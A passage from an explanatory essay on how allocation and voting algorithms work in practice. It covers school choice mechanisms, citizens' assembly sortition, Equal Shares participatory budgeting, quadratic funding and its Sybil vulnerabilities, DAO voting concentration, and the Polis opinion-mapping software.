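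Top trading cycles, which lets children swap priorities, is also strategy-proof, and a community task force had recommended it after more than a year of meetings with parents. Suppose that Ben's first choice is now Y and his second is X, and the rest of the example stays the same. Deferred acceptance sends Ana to Y and Ben to X, so each gets the school the other wanted. Top trading cycles lets them swap, and Cal goes to Z either way. But Cal could then complain that Ana had got into X with a lower priority than Cal's. Payzant thought that some priorities, such as having a sibling at the school, shouldn't be tradable, and that trading would be harder to explain. Each rule's effect on the three children can be worked out mathematically, but someone still had to judge whether Cal's complaint should count.

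In *Leveling the Playing Field* (2008), Parag Pathak and Tayfun Sönmez, two of the economists who advised the city, studied the Boston mechanism with two kinds of families. Sincere families list their true preferences, while sophisticated ones submit whichever list serves them best given what everyone else does. The lists are in equilibrium when no sophisticated family could do better by changing its own. Pathak and Sönmez proved that in every equilibrium, sincere students in effect lose their priority to sophisticated ones, as honest Ana lost hers to Cal. In the equilibrium that is best for students, every sophisticated student does at least as well as under deferred acceptance, so sophisticated families could lose from the reform.

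Some honest families can still lose from the change. *Playing on a Level Field* (Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm, 2020) proves that in large random markets where priorities leave many applicants tied, many sincere students can prefer the Boston mechanism and many sophisticated students can prefer deferred acceptance. The firmer argument for Boston's reform is that a family no longer needs to research its rivals to use the priority it already has.

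### New York parents decode the lottery

New York City also uses deferred acceptance to assign about 150,000 children a year to middle and high schools. Each applicant gets one random number, which breaks ties at every school. In 2021, after the pandemic disrupted tests and grades, the city began relying on these numbers much more. That year nearly 5,000 high school applicants, or 7%, got none of the 12 schools they could list.

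The education department at first refused to tell families their numbers. Amélie Marian, a Rutgers University computer scientist who worked with the parents, writes in *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability through Crowdsourcing* (2023) that the department called them long strings of numbers and letters that parents couldn't understand. The department gave way after a parents' group organised requests under the state's freedom of information law. It first released the numbers by email after the 2021 results, and in the next admission season it put them on its website before applications were due.

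Parents received a string of 32 characters and almost no explanation. Marian recognised the strings as hexadecimal numbers, which are written with sixteen symbols, 0 to 9 and then a to f, but she didn't know how the department used them. By pooling families' numbers and results, she worked out that the department sorted the strings from left to right and put lower ones first. The first two characters are therefore enough to estimate a child's place in the queue. There are 256 possible pairs, and "3a" is the 59th, so a child whose string begins with it is about 23% of the way down.

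The department objected that nobody could calculate a child's exact rank until applications had closed. That is true, but it doesn't matter for large groups, where the child's number gives a close estimate. In Marian's simulations of a school with 600 applicants, a number beginning with "3a" fell between the 21st and 25th percentiles 80% of the time. The estimate for the whole city was even closer.

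Releasing numbers before families apply gives them some room for strategy, but less than in the gaming that Boston had got rid of. A family with a bad number can replace a long shot with a likelier school, but it should still rank its 12 schools in honest order, and it can't fake the number. The cap of 12 had already weakened the guarantee of strategy-proofness, because a child could be rejected by all 12. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, warn that decision-makers can use the fear of gaming to protect themselves from scrutiny. They define gaming as behaviour that gets people results they don't deserve, and exclude the use of information to avoid an unjustified refusal, so the New York parents weren't gaming by their definition.

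Some parents suspected that the strings secretly encoded a child's school or background, and others thought that one number for all schools was unfair to the unlucky. Marian answers the second complaint with earlier research, which found that separate draws for each school would leave the risk of getting no offer about the same and slightly reduce the chance of getting a first choice. The department could have prevented much of the suspicion by explaining this at the start.

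The parents also got further than an official inquiry had. In 2018 the city set up a task force to recommend how to review its automated systems, and after 18 months its members had not seen one. Much like the Uber drivers in Britain, the parents had a legal right to the records they needed, in this case their own children's, and a narrow question they could answer by pooling them.

If families must decode a hexadecimal string themselves, those who find the right blog post still have an advantage. A tool on the application website is fairer, and Chalkbeat's *Middle and high school admissions season is here* (2024) reports that the city introduced one that year to estimate a high school applicant's chances at a particular programme from the random number, home borough, grades and other facts. The city also began letting high school applicants list more than 12 schools. Outside checking continued,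 and in *2025 NYC HS Admission Lottery Results*, Marian (2025) again asked families for their results to identify each school's cutoff.

### San Francisco's sound mechanism and unequal schools

San Francisco adopted a strategy-proof rule in 2011, a variant of top trading cycles. Families could rank any number of schools anywhere in the city. After siblings, priority went to children from areas where schools had the lowest test scores. The district wanted to reduce racial isolation, give fairer access to good schools and make the process transparent. By December 2018 its school board had concluded that segregation had increased and that parents were widely dissatisfied, and it voted to replace the system.

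For *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World*, Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) interviewed 13 parents, read online discussions and analysed 4,594 kindergarten applications from 2017. None of the parents felt they clearly understood the algorithm. They called it "the lottery", and many people thought it was mostly or entirely random, although chance only broke ties. Some people had told one parent to list as many schools as possible, and others had said to list just two. Listing just two could only do harm, since a shorter list never improves a child's chances under this rule. A strategy-proof rule doesn't save families any effort if they don't know it is strategy-proof or don't believe it.

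Choosing which schools to list was also hard work. The district had 72 elementary programmes, and one parent compared the school tours to a full-time job. Families with priority for underserved areas listed 5.5 schools on average, compared with 11.6 for other families. Robertson and colleagues suggest that this may reflect more strategic behaviour among better-off families, but a long list is weak evidence of strategy, because an honest family should list every acceptable school. They also acknowledge a simpler explanation, that parents with priority had little need for a long list because 96% of their children got their first choice.

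That 96% compares with 58% for other children, but the children with priority enrolled in lower-scoring schools. On average, 45% of third-graders at their schools met the state's English standard, against 57% at other children's schools. A place at a better school across the city is little use to a family that can't get there. When a school district counsellor suggested a school three blocks uphill to a parent who had no car and whose child had special needs, the parent said that would be impossible in the rain. Black parents had also raised concerns about racism in the more diverse schools.

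The algorithm was designed to satisfy families' preferences, which were already divided by race and income, so it could work perfectly and still produce segregated schools. This convincingly explains why the mechanism didn't integrate the schools, but a rise in segregation after 2011 doesn't prove that the mechanism caused it. Robertson and colleagues also interviewed too few low-income, Black and Hispanic parents to explain those families' choices.

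The lottery did help children with priority attend higher-scoring schools than those near home. At the schools they attended, 45% of pupils met the English standard, compared with about 32% at the average school near their homes. Test scores are a rough guide to a school's quality, since they partly reflect its pupils' advantages. Still, around three-quarters of these children enrolled outside the low-scoring areas, which suggests their families valued being able to leave.

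San Francisco has taken years to choose a replacement. KALW's *San Francisco School Board Votes To Change Elementary School Assignment Policy* (2020) reported that in December 2020 the board approved a plan to divide the city into zones and let parents apply only within their own. The pandemic, administrative problems and budget deficits delayed the plan. SFUSD's *April 2025 Update* (2025) said the district would keep citywide choice for 2026–27, and the board then dropped the zones from its options.

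On 13 October 2026 the board voted 5–2 to move to neighbourhood schools. The plan would guarantee every child a place near home and let families apply elsewhere only for citywide programmes such as language immersion. Maxwell (2026), in *SF School Board Approves New Neighborhood Enrollment Plan Limiting School Choice*, reports that the board passed over an option that would have let families apply to other schools with unfilled places. In a district survey of nearly 3,000 people, 72% said this option would meet their needs, compared with 48% for the one the board chose. According to SFUSD (2026), the final vote is due on 13 April 2027 and the new system would start in the 2028–29 school year.

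Supporters on the board argued that unrestricted choice helps families who have time to navigate it, while schools in poorer areas lose pupils and resources. Opponents replied that a child assigned to a struggling school needs a way out. Boehm (2026) found in *S.F. parents hate the school enrollment lottery* that many families doubted the district would create enough good neighbourhood schools.

A neighbourhood rule is easier to understand than any matching algorithm, and it ends the advantage of knowing how to fill in the form. It also makes the attendance boundaries much more important and favours families who can afford to live inside the right ones. Officials and demographers have yet to draw the new boundaries.

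Researchers had tried to show the board the trade-offs between its options. *School choice in San Francisco* (Roth, 2026) discusses the vote alongside a study by Lo, Mentzer and colleagues, who had worked with the district since 2019 and used past applications to simulate several policies. Zones with reserved places reduced the concentration of minority pupils in high-poverty schools and kept children close to home, but limited their choice of schools. Citywide choice with reserved places and priority based on distance reduced segregation further, but made assignments less predictable. No policy was best on every measure, so even with the simulations to inform them, the board's elected members still had to decide between integration, predictability and choice.

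### Drawing a citizens' assembly

San Francisco's survey included only people who chose to answer it, a common problem in public consultations. Citizens' assemblies are meant to avoid this through sortition, the choice of decision-makers by lottery. Residents drawn at random study a question, discuss it and make recommendations. Irish assemblies on same-sex marriage and abortion led to changes in the constitution, and Paris and Brussels now have permanent assemblies.

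Organisers send out random invitations, but people with free time, confidence and an interest in politics are more likely to accept. The pool of volunteers is therefore usually very different from the population. A plain lottery among volunteers would reproduce that difference, so organisers set quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and education.

Quotas make the panel look more like the public, but they give volunteers unequal chances of being chosen. Suppose half of a town's adults are graduates, but 80 of its 100 volunteers are. If a panel of ten must have five graduates and five non-graduates, each graduate has a chance of 5 in 80, or about 6%, and each non-graduate has a chance of 5 in 20, or 25%. No algorithm can remove this difference without breaking the quotas.

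Combining several quotas can create further inequalities that a better algorithm can remove. For example, a panel of two might need one man and one woman, one of them under 40 and the other older. The 20 volunteers are nine older men, nine younger women, one younger man and one older woman. The younger man can serve only with the older woman, which makes one possible panel. The other 18 volunteers can form 81. If an organiser picks one of these 82 panels at random, the younger man has a 1.2% chance of serving and each older man has an 11% chance.

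Flanigan and colleagues addressed this problem in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (2021) with an algorithm called Leximin. It sets the probability of drawing each possible panel so that the volunteer least likely to serve has as high a chance as the quotas allow. It then raises the next-lowest chance as far as it can without reducing the first, and so on. In the example, it draws the younger man and the older woman together 10% of the time and shares the other 90% equally among the remaining volunteers, so all 20 people have a 10% chance. Real quotas rarely allow perfect equality, but on data from ten actual assemblies the algorithm gave substantially fairer chances than the best earlier method. Organisers had used it to select more than 40 assemblies by the time the paper appeared.

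### Public draws and false answers

If a computer picks the panel, the public has to trust whoever ran it. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) points to later work by Flanigan's group on how to draw a panel transparently from the computed probabilities. The organiser publishes a numbered list of panels and draws a number in public. For the panel of two, ten numbered pairs are enough. Nine of the pairs match each older man with a different younger woman, and the tenth matches the younger man with the older woman. Anyone can check that each volunteer appears once, then watch someone draw one ball out of ten.

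Under this list, an older man never serves with any of the other eight younger women. Many other lists would also have given everyone a 10% chance, so someone, or some piece of software, has to choose between them. *Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) proposes spreading the probability as evenly as possible over all the panels that meet the quotas. This gives the same result as drawing panels at random until one fits, but is much faster to compute, and it leaves no further choice once the quotas are fixed. In the example, however, the younger man's chance would fall back to 1.2%. Organisers have to decide whether equal chances for each volunteer matter more than a draw that favours no particular combination of people.

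Volunteers can also lie. In the town with 80 graduates, a graduate who claimed not to have a degree would raise their chance of selection from about 6% to about 24%. Leximin protects people from very low chances but doesn't limit the very high ones that make lying worthwhile. An alternative called Minimax lowers the highest chance as far as possible. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) found that Minimax often leaves many volunteers with no chance, and proposes a compromise, Goldilocks, which is meant to avoid both extremes. Organisers can also check some answers, such as age, though they can hardly verify a political opinion.

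Even a well-chosen panel can become unbalanced when members drop out. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) presents ways of choosing substitutes, using data from two organisations that run assemblies.

The organisers or the convener (the body that starts the consultation) set the quotas, and all these algorithms take them as given. If an assembly on housing has quotas for age and education but none for tenants, even the fairest possible draw could produce a panel of homeowners. Quotas also can't guarantee that volunteers think like the people who ignored their invitations. A 25-year-old who gives up several weekends to discuss climate policy may count towards the quota for young people without being typical of them. Publishing the quotas lets critics object to them before the draw, but it doesn't give critics a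 say in the assembly's question or oblige the convener to act on the answer.

### Somebody still gets school Z

The successful reforms worked by making private knowledge less valuable. Boston parents no longer needed to know which schools would fill up, and New York parents could all see a number that only the education department had known. When an assembly's panel is drawn in public from a published list, the organiser cannot swap it for a more convenient one. People could check these rules because the inputs were a few recorded facts and random numbers, whereas a model that predicts fraud relies on judgements about the past that are much harder to inspect. Outsiders also needed some leverage, such as a newspaper report, a records law or researchers with access to the data.

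None of the school rules added a place at a good school. In the example with X, Y and Z, one child goes to Z under every rule, and the reform only changed whether that child was Ana or Cal. If nobody wants Z, the remedy is to improve it or to add seats at X and Y, and both cost money.

A rule that lets families rank schools honestly without hurting their chances can at least show where that money is needed. Boston's officials complained that they couldn't tell which schools families really wanted, because so many rankings were strategic, and they expected deferred acceptance to give them better information. Officials could then use a school's low ranking as a reason to invest in it or to close it, and Robertson and colleagues warn that closures often fall on schools serving poor children of colour.

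## How do counting rules change who gets public money?

In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects and vote on them, and the city pays for the winners from part of its budget. Porto Alegre in Brazil started the practice in 1989, and early studies found that it moved money towards poorer districts and basic services, as Yang and Scheurer recount in *Komitee Equal Shares* (2025). Participatory budgeting has since spread widely in Poland. Kraków funded 163 of 1,100 proposals in 2024, at a cost of 46 million złoty (€10.8 million), according to Notes from Poland's *Citizens' budgets are quietly transforming Poland's cities, towns and villages* (2025).

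### One set of ballots, two results

Most cities rank projects by votes and fund them from the top until the money runs out. Suppose ten voters have €100,000 to spend on projects that cost €30,000 each. Six of them approve projects A1, A2 and A3, and the other four approve B. The three A projects have six votes each, so the city funds all of them. The remaining €10,000 is too little for B, so the four voters who approved it get nothing.

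The Method of Equal Shares, which the computer scientist Dominik Peters and colleagues introduced, uses the same ballots differently.

1. Each voter receives an equal share of the budget, here €10,000. The money is virtual, and voters can spend it only on projects they approved.
2. The six supporters of A1 pay €5,000 each for it. They do the same for A2 and have nothing left.
3. Nobody can pay for A3, so the rule skips it.
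4. The four supporters of B have €40,000 between them and pay €7,500 each.

Both rules spend €90,000. Equal Shares funds A1, A2 and B, so the majority gets two projects and the minority gets one.

Some cities let voters distribute points, and supporters then pay in proportion to the points they gave. A project that costs *c* is affordable at a price of *q* per point if

c = Σ min(q · uᵢ, bᵢ),

where uᵢ is the number of points voter *i* gave the project and bᵢ is the money that voter has left. The rule buys the project with the lowest *q*, deducts the payments and repeats until nobody can afford anything else.

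The difference matters most when one group is well organised. Democracy Technologies reports that schools are very good at mobilising parents and can dominate a vote. A large enough group of parents could take the whole budget under the usual rule, but Equal Shares lets them spend only their own part of it.

### The first test, in Wieliczka

The Polish town of Wieliczka was the first to use Equal Shares, in April 2023. It had 1 million złoty (about €220,000) for environmental projects, and 6,586 residents voted on 64 proposals. *Wieliczka Zielony Milion ("Green Million") 2023* (Flis, Faliszewski, Peters and colleagues, 2023) compares the result with what the usual rule would have produced from the same ballots.

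| Measure | Equal Shares | Usual rule |
|---|---|---|
| Projects funded | 30 | 23 |
| Voters who got none of their choices | 18% | 28% |
| The same, among people who chose at least two projects | 9% | 15% |
| Average number of a voter's choices that won | 1.61 | 1.47 |
| Longest distance from a resident to a funded project | 3.4 km | 6.1 km |

The usual rule would have left the southern part of the municipality without any projects. This comparison isn't independent, because Peters is on the team that made it, but the team published a technical report so others can check the calculation. We can't tell from the comparison how residents would have voted, or what they would have proposed, if they had expected the usual rule. Counting projects also favours Equal Shares, because it funded more of the cheap ones. The fall in the number of voters who got nothing is better evidence that Equal Shares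 spread influence.

Some losses were hard to accept. Project 21, an educational nature path, cost 100,000 złoty and lost although less popular projects won. Forty-three percent of its supporters had also chosen a more popular scheme to replant green areas, and they paid 40,000 złoty towards it. After helping to fund several other winning projects, the path's supporters had 93,900 złoty left, too little to fund the path. They can check this explanation, but it is harder to follow than being told that their project came seventh and the money ran out after six.

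It also gives voters a reason to vote strategically. People who expect a popular project to win anyway can leave it off their ballots and save their shares for something else. Parents in Boston had to make similar guesses under the city's old school assignment rule, although a wrong guess about a tree-planting project does much less harm.

### What to do with unspent money

Each voter in Wieliczka started with an equal share of the budget, about 152 złoty. Many couldn't spend theirs, because about half had chosen only one project, and some of those projects had too little support. To fix this, the software repeated the whole calculation with one more złoty per voter each time, until the budget was used up or the next result would have exceeded it (*Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting*, 2023).

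Each voter's share reached 313 złoty, and the winning projects cost 995,079 złoty in total. A project costing 50,000 złoty narrowly missed funding because its supporters had only 49,998 złoty left. One more złoty each would have paid for it, but would also have taken the total above 1 million złoty.

By the end, voters held more than 2 million złoty in virtual money, twice the real budget. Some voters spent all of their 313 złoty and others spent none. "Everyone decides on an equal part of the budget" therefore describes what voters start with, but their actual influence varies. Yang and Scheurer list newer versions that deal with leftover money in other ways, including one that allows limited overspending on projects with broad support.

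### Aarau's good result and modest turnout

The Swiss city of Aarau used a counting rule called Equal Shares in June 2023 to distribute 50,000 francs, a little over two francs per resident. Voters divided ten points among at least three projects. Equal Shares funded 17 of the 33 projects, whereas the usual rule would have funded seven. Pournaras (2025), in *Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience*, reports that 12 cheaper projects replaced two expensive ones that ranked third and sixth in popularity. By his measure, this raised the share of citizens whose preferences the result satisfied from 50% to 75%. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) reports that every district received some money, which would not have happened under the usual rule.

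The city had hoped for 5,000 voters. Pournaras reports 1,703 out of 14,310 eligible people, a turnout of 12%. But anyone with a valid Swiss social security number could take part, and the city's final report, *Stadtidee* (Odermatt, Good and Najdl, 2025), says that only 1,330 of the voters lived in Aarau. Local turnout was therefore lower than 12%. People with foreign passports were also less likely to vote than Swiss citizens. Equal Shares divides influence fairly among those who vote, so it does little to help groups with low turnout.

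Pournaras, one of the researchers who worked with the city, helped survey residents before and after the vote. Afterwards, 26% more people preferred the new method and 44% more considered it fairer. These figures are encouraging, but 3,593 people answered the first survey and only 808 the second, and people who enjoyed the process may have been more willing to answer twice. The city's report is less positive. Support for using the method again averaged 6.49 on a scale from 1 to 10, and staff found the method difficult to explain, even though the city had described it on its website and in workshops. Among people who had proposed ideas, 94% were positive about the submission phase and 62% about the vote.

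Winning the vote didn't guarantee that a project would be completed. By the end of 2024, residents had completed nine of the 17 winning projects, five had extensions and three had failed, including public bicycle pumps. The city had spent 29,262 francs on the projects and about 59,000 on outside help, publicity and events, not counting staff time. Some of this cost came from trying something new and working with researchers, but it would be hard to justify every year for such a small fund.

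City officials also had a large influence before anyone voted. Residents submitted 161 ideas, and officials checked whether they were feasible. After rejections, withdrawals and mergers, 33 reached the ballot. The city set the size of the budget. Equal Shares made residents' influence more equal within those limits, but it didn't let residents change them.

### Is a popular project worth several small ones?

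*Fair Voting Outcomes with Impact and Novelty Compromises?* (2024) applied Equal Shares to past elections and found that it often drops one of the four most popular projects. These projects are usually expensive. Pournaras reports that welfare, education and culture gain under the rule, while infrastructure and environmental projects lose. He suggests paying for large projects in stages, such as one stretch of a cycle network at a time. That works for cycle lanes but not for a footbridge, which is useless until it is finished. A city can pay for the footbridge from its ordinary budget instead, and Democracy Technologies notes that school extensions proposed by residents are often funded this way.

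Nelissen (2023), in *An Empirical Analysis of Participatory Budgeting in Amsterdam*, recounted 35 participatory budgeting votes and found that Equal Shares did better than the usual rule on every notion of fairness in the study but slightly reduced voters' total satisfaction. That small loss seems acceptable because participatory budgeting is supposed to include people whom ordinary politics overlooks, although a city that cared only about total satisfaction could reasonably prefer the usual rule.

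Pournaras also describes a test with more than 50,000 simulated voters, in which AI models predicted how abstainers would have voted. Prediction errors changed the winners less under Equal Shares than under the usual rule. This suggests that Equal Shares is more stable, though that is a weak reason to let software vote for people who abstain.

### Residents who chose how far to trust the algorithm

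Świecie in Poland and Assen in the Netherlands have also adopted Equal Shares. In Winterthur, Switzerland, a foundation invites residents by lottery to distribute its money for culture. At the final meeting in 2024, 35 residents could change the budget on a screen and see which projects Equal Shares would fund. Yang and Bachmann report in *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) that the residents decided to let Equal Shares allocate half the money. The rule chose 18 projects, and the residents chose another 17 by discussion.

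A year later, 38 residents used an extended version to give 378,901 francs to 43 projects. They first agreed on eight aims for the funding, and small groups judged the proposals against those aims. Both the groups and their individual members then received virtual money. The software produced a "voting receipt" for each funded project, showing how much had come from individuals and how much from the groups.

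A receipt is a practical answer to the complaint that Equal Shares is hard to explain, because people can see who paid for what without learning a formula. But these residents had several meetings to learn the system, while most voters in a town would give it a few minutes. Scheurer also works for the foundation that provides the money. Even so, Winterthur let its residents decide how much to leave to the algorithm, a choice Amsterdam's benefit recipients never had.

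### Quadratic funding and the hundred false accounts

Equal Shares needs a reliable list of voters. Quadratic funding, which *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods* (2018) set out, has a similar need that is harder to meet online. People give their own money to projects, and a matching fund tops up the gifts. A project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts:

F = (√g₁ + √g₂ + … + √gₙ)².

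A project that receives 100 gifts of €1 gets (100 × √1)², or €10,000, of which the matching fund pays €9,900. A project that receives one gift of €100 gets (√100)², or €100, and the fund adds nothing. The formula therefore strongly favours many small donors over one large donor who gives the same total.

The square roots also help correct the usual shortfall in voluntary gifts, which arises because people deciding how much to give to a park consider only their own enjoyment. If S is the sum of all the square roots, an extra euro from donor *i* raises the park's total by S/√gᵢ euros. The donor therefore keeps giving until another euro for the park is worth only √gᵢ/S to them. These values add up to 1 across all donors, so the park grows until one more euro of funding is worth one euro to its donors combined, which is economists' usual test for the right amount.

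This proof assumes a large enough matching fund and donors who each act alone and use one account. A donor with €100 can break the last assumption by opening a hundred accounts and giving €1 from each, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. The formula counts the accounts as a hundred people and gives the project a total of €10,000. If the donor also owns the project, they get back their €100 and take €9,900 from the fund. Splitting any gift equally among *k* accounts multiplies the total by *k*.

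Real people can also exploit the formula together. Suppose two project owners each have €100. If each gives it all to their own project, both projects get €100. If each gives €50 to both projects, each project gets (2√50)², or €200. Either owner could take the other's €50 and give nothing back, so the deal is risky if they meet only once. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) shows that people can sustain such deals when they expect to meet again. Gitcoin, a platform that uses quadratic funding to support software and other projects, runs repeated rounds in which the same projects can take part, and it had completed eight by December 2020.

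Gitcoin's main defence against false accounts is Passport. Users link one or more social media accounts and pay some tokens, which makes each extra identity more expensive. *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024) judges that Gitcoin gave up some decentralisation for a new way of counting votes, since a management team runs the checks and decides which proposals to list. Screened results don't show how many false accounts got through, so they are poor evidence that the defence works. Aarau used social security numbers, which are a stronger check, but a worldwide website can't rely on one country's records.

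The 2018 paper also recommended auditing small groups that receive large sums, with penalties much larger than the amount gained by fraud. It described collusion as the harder problem, because organisers want supporters of a project to encourage one another. Optimism, a blockchain network that rewards projects for useful work they have already done, prevents voters from splitting their votes among many accounts. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) shows that under a square-root rule, two Optimism voters could still increase their power by about 41% each by trading support. Identity checks can't prevent this, because both voters are real people.

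### One vote per token

Many blockchain organisations avoid identity checks by counting money instead of people. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, manages software and often a large treasury through votes by people who hold its tokens. Anyone can read its code, and many of its votes are on a blockchain, a public record that many computers keep. Each token usually carries one vote, so someone who splits a hundred tokens between a hundred accounts gains no extra votes.

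Square-root voting would give small holders more weight, but it would also bring back the false accounts. Any rule that gives small holdings more votes per token rewards a large holder for pretending to be many small ones. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026) calculated the cost of matching all the honest votes in five organisations. At Uniswap, which runs a large exchange for crypto tokens, the cost fell from about $300 million under one vote per token to $74,900 under square-root voting with false accounts. In all five organisations it fell more than a thousandfold. The calculation assumes that honest holders vote as they did before, but a visible attack would probably prompt more of them to vote.

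One vote per token is safe from this trick, but it gives the most power to the richest holders. Several recent studies have measured the result.

- Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026), in *Systematizing DAO Governance*, studied delegates, to whom other holders assign their votes. In the median organisation, the largest delegate controlled about 42% of the delegated votes and the top ten about 98%.
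- Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, examined 48 organisations with large treasuries. In 39 of them, the top ten token holders had more than half the voting power.
- *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an analysis of 342 organisations in which voters with more than 5% of a proposal's votes controlled 76.2% of the voting power.
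- *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) calculated the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has equal power and close to 1 when one holder has it all. It was above 0.94 in five major organisations.

Madhwal and colleagues also looked at quorums, the minimum number of votes that makes a decision valid. In 24 of the 38 organisations where delegates could reach the quorum, the largest delegate could reach it alone. That delegate might still be outvoted, and the study found no proof that large delegates work together. But turnout in recent votes was only about 4.3% of the token supply in the median organisation.

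Unequal wealth only partly explains the concentration of voting power. Pahari and colleagues found that safeguards had made it worse. Some organisations require holders to lock up their tokens before voting, so that nobody can buy votes, pass a harmful proposal and sell immediately. None of the organisations with this rule had suffered such an attack. But at Curve, a crypto exchange, holders must lock tokens for up to four years to get full voting power and the largest share of the profits. Many give their tokens to a company called Convex, which keeps the votes and gives them a tradable substitute. Convex now controls 53% of Curve's voting power.

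Because everyone can see these arrangements, people can sometimes object in time to change the outcome. In 2022 Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, registered to vote at Uniswap with its customers' tokens. After a public outcry it withdrew and called the registration a mistake. At Indexed Finance, a warning from one prominent member brought out enough last-minute votes to protect money in the treasury. Such objections would be much harder to raise at a company that kept its voting records private.

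But small token holders don't gain voting power by seeing in public records who has it. Someone who discovers that one delegate has 42% of the votes can complain, persuade others or sell their tokens, but can't outvote the delegate on their own. The records also list accounts rather than the people behind them. One person may control several large accounts, and an exchange's account may hold the tokens of thousands of customers, so power could be more or less concentrated than it appears.

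Pahari and colleagues propose letting an exchange pass votes on to its customers in proportion to what they own. The 0x Protocol offers some support for splitting votes this way. It already lets one account divide its votes among several delegates, and it was the only organisation in their study where delegation made power less concentrated. Elsewhere, token holders would have to vote for the change, and in most of these organisations the ten largest holders could together block it.

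## Do online opinion maps give citizens influence over laws?

Participatory budgeting starts from a list of projects with prices, but many public questions don't come with such a list. A government that wants to regulate Uber first has to find out which rules drivers, passengers and taxi firms would accept. Polis, a free program built after the Occupy Wall Street and Arab Spring protests of 2011, helps with this earlier step. Participants write short statements and vote on each other's, and the software maps who agrees with whom. The map has no legal force, so citizens gain influence only if it represents them well and the government acts on it.

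### From votes to a map

Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, and Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, describe how a Polis conversation works.

1. The convener sets the topic and writes some opening statements.
2. Participants see one statement at a time and choose to agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of up to 140 characters, but they can't reply to anyone else's.
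3. The software records the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Most of the table stays empty. A typical conversation in Gelauff's collection had 128 statements and about 33 votes per participant.
4. The software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement.
5. With 128 statements, each participant is now a point in a space of 128 dimensions, which nobody can draw. A standard method called principal component analysis finds the flat surface that lies closest to all the points and moves each point onto it. The result is a two-dimensional map on which people who voted alike are usually near each other.
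6. A second standard method, k-means, sorts the participants into two to five groups, keeping each person as close as possible to the centre of their group.
7. The software scores each statement by how well it does in every group.

The score multiplies the groups' agreement rates, after a small adjustment:

score = product over all groups of (agreed + 1) / (voted + 2)

The added numbers stop a handful of votes from producing an extreme rate. One agreement from one voter counts as 2/3 instead of 100%.

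Suppose the software has found a group of 100 people and a group of 20, and everyone has voted on two statements.

| | Agree in group of 100 | Agree in group of 20 | Overall support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement 1 | 90 | 2 | 77% | 91/102 × 3/22 ≈ 0.12 |
| Statement 2 | 70 | 14 | 70% | 71/102 × 15/22 ≈ 0.47 |

Statement 1 has more supporters, but statement 2 ranks far higher because both groups like it. This ranking method is a form of bridging, which favours statements that have support from people who usually disagree. Community Notes, the correction system on X, applies a related idea to ratings.

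Multiplication gives the group of 20 as much weight as the group of 100. This protects a minority from being outvoted, but it also gives the minority something close to a veto over what counts as consensus, so people have a reason to fake a minority. Polis usually recognises participants by a browser cookie, and someone who clears it can return as a new person. False accounts are therefore a problem here, as they are in quadratic funding. Gelauff excluded two conversations because of doubts about the integrity of their votes.

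### What the developers decide

Gelauff analysed 119 conversations held between 2015 and 2026, each with at least 100 participants, and found that the software's developers, the convener and the participants all shape the result.

The developers decide how the software forms groups, and the consensus score depends on those groups. Suppose 64 people in the group of 100 and 13 in the group of 20 agree with a third statement. It scores 0.41, just behind statement 2. Now suppose the software splits the 100 people into groups of 60 and 40. If 58 of the 60 but only 12 of the 40 agree with statement 2, its score falls to 0.20. If 38 of the 60 and 26 of the 40 agree with the third statement, it scores 0.26 and moves ahead, even though nobody has changed their vote.

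Real groupings are uncertain enough for this to matter. Polis updates its map as votes arrive, starting each time from the previous map, so the final groups depend partly on the order in which people voted. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone, the result differed from the published number in 42 of 112 conversations. Neither number is necessarily right, but outsiders can't reproduce the published groups from the data that Polis releases, whereas anyone with the ballots can recount an election held under Equal Shares. Polis also looks for at least two groups, so a report that "two camps emerged" is weak evidence that the public has two camps.

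The software also chooses which statement each person sees next. Since 2018 its designers have intended to give each statement a weight of

[(1 − p)(E + 1)a × (1 + 8 × 2^(−S/5))]²

Here *a* and *p* are the adjusted shares of people who agreed and passed, *E* measures how far the statement lies from the centre of the map, and *S* is the number of votes so far. The part containing *S* favours new statements. The factor *a* favours popular ones, and squaring the result makes their advantage large. After ten votes, *a* is 11/12 for a statement that everyone supported and 1/12 for one that everyone opposed. If both are equally far from the centre, the popular one is 11², or 121, times as likely to come up next.

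This rule saves people from voting on hopeless proposals. But if the first few readers of a statement happen to dislike it, it may never reach the people who would have supported it. From March 2025 to July 2026, a programming error switched the weighting off, and statements appeared more or less at random. Gelauff found the error because the code is public. Conveners who ran consultations in those months had little reason to suspect that participants weren't seeing the selection the designers intended.

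### What conveners and participants decide

Conveners wrote a median of 23 statements before voting opened, and in 61% of conversations they added more later. They also decided which of the participants' statements others could vote on. Across 112 conversations, they rejected about 45% of participants' statements, though a few very large conversations dominate that figure. The median rejection rate was 14% in conversations where people could finish the available statements and 30% where the list kept growing. Some rejections must have removed spam, duplicates or abuse. But Polis doesn't tell participants whether the convener accepted their statements, so they can't contest a rejection.

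The median first session lasted about four minutes, only about one participant in twelve returned, and about 16% wrote a statement. The median participant voted on 93% of the available statements when conveners kept the list short, but only 15% when the list kept growing. People with short lists also cast slightly more votes, 33 compared with 27, perhaps because they could see the end of the list.

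A short list therefore gives a more complete picture of opinion, but the convener writes more of the list. An open list lets citizens raise matters that officials hadn't considered, but most people never see most of those ideas. Gelauff didn't assign conveners to one approach or the other, so the difference in votes may have other causes. The collection also isn't representative, since one Slovak organisation ran 22 of the 119 conversations.

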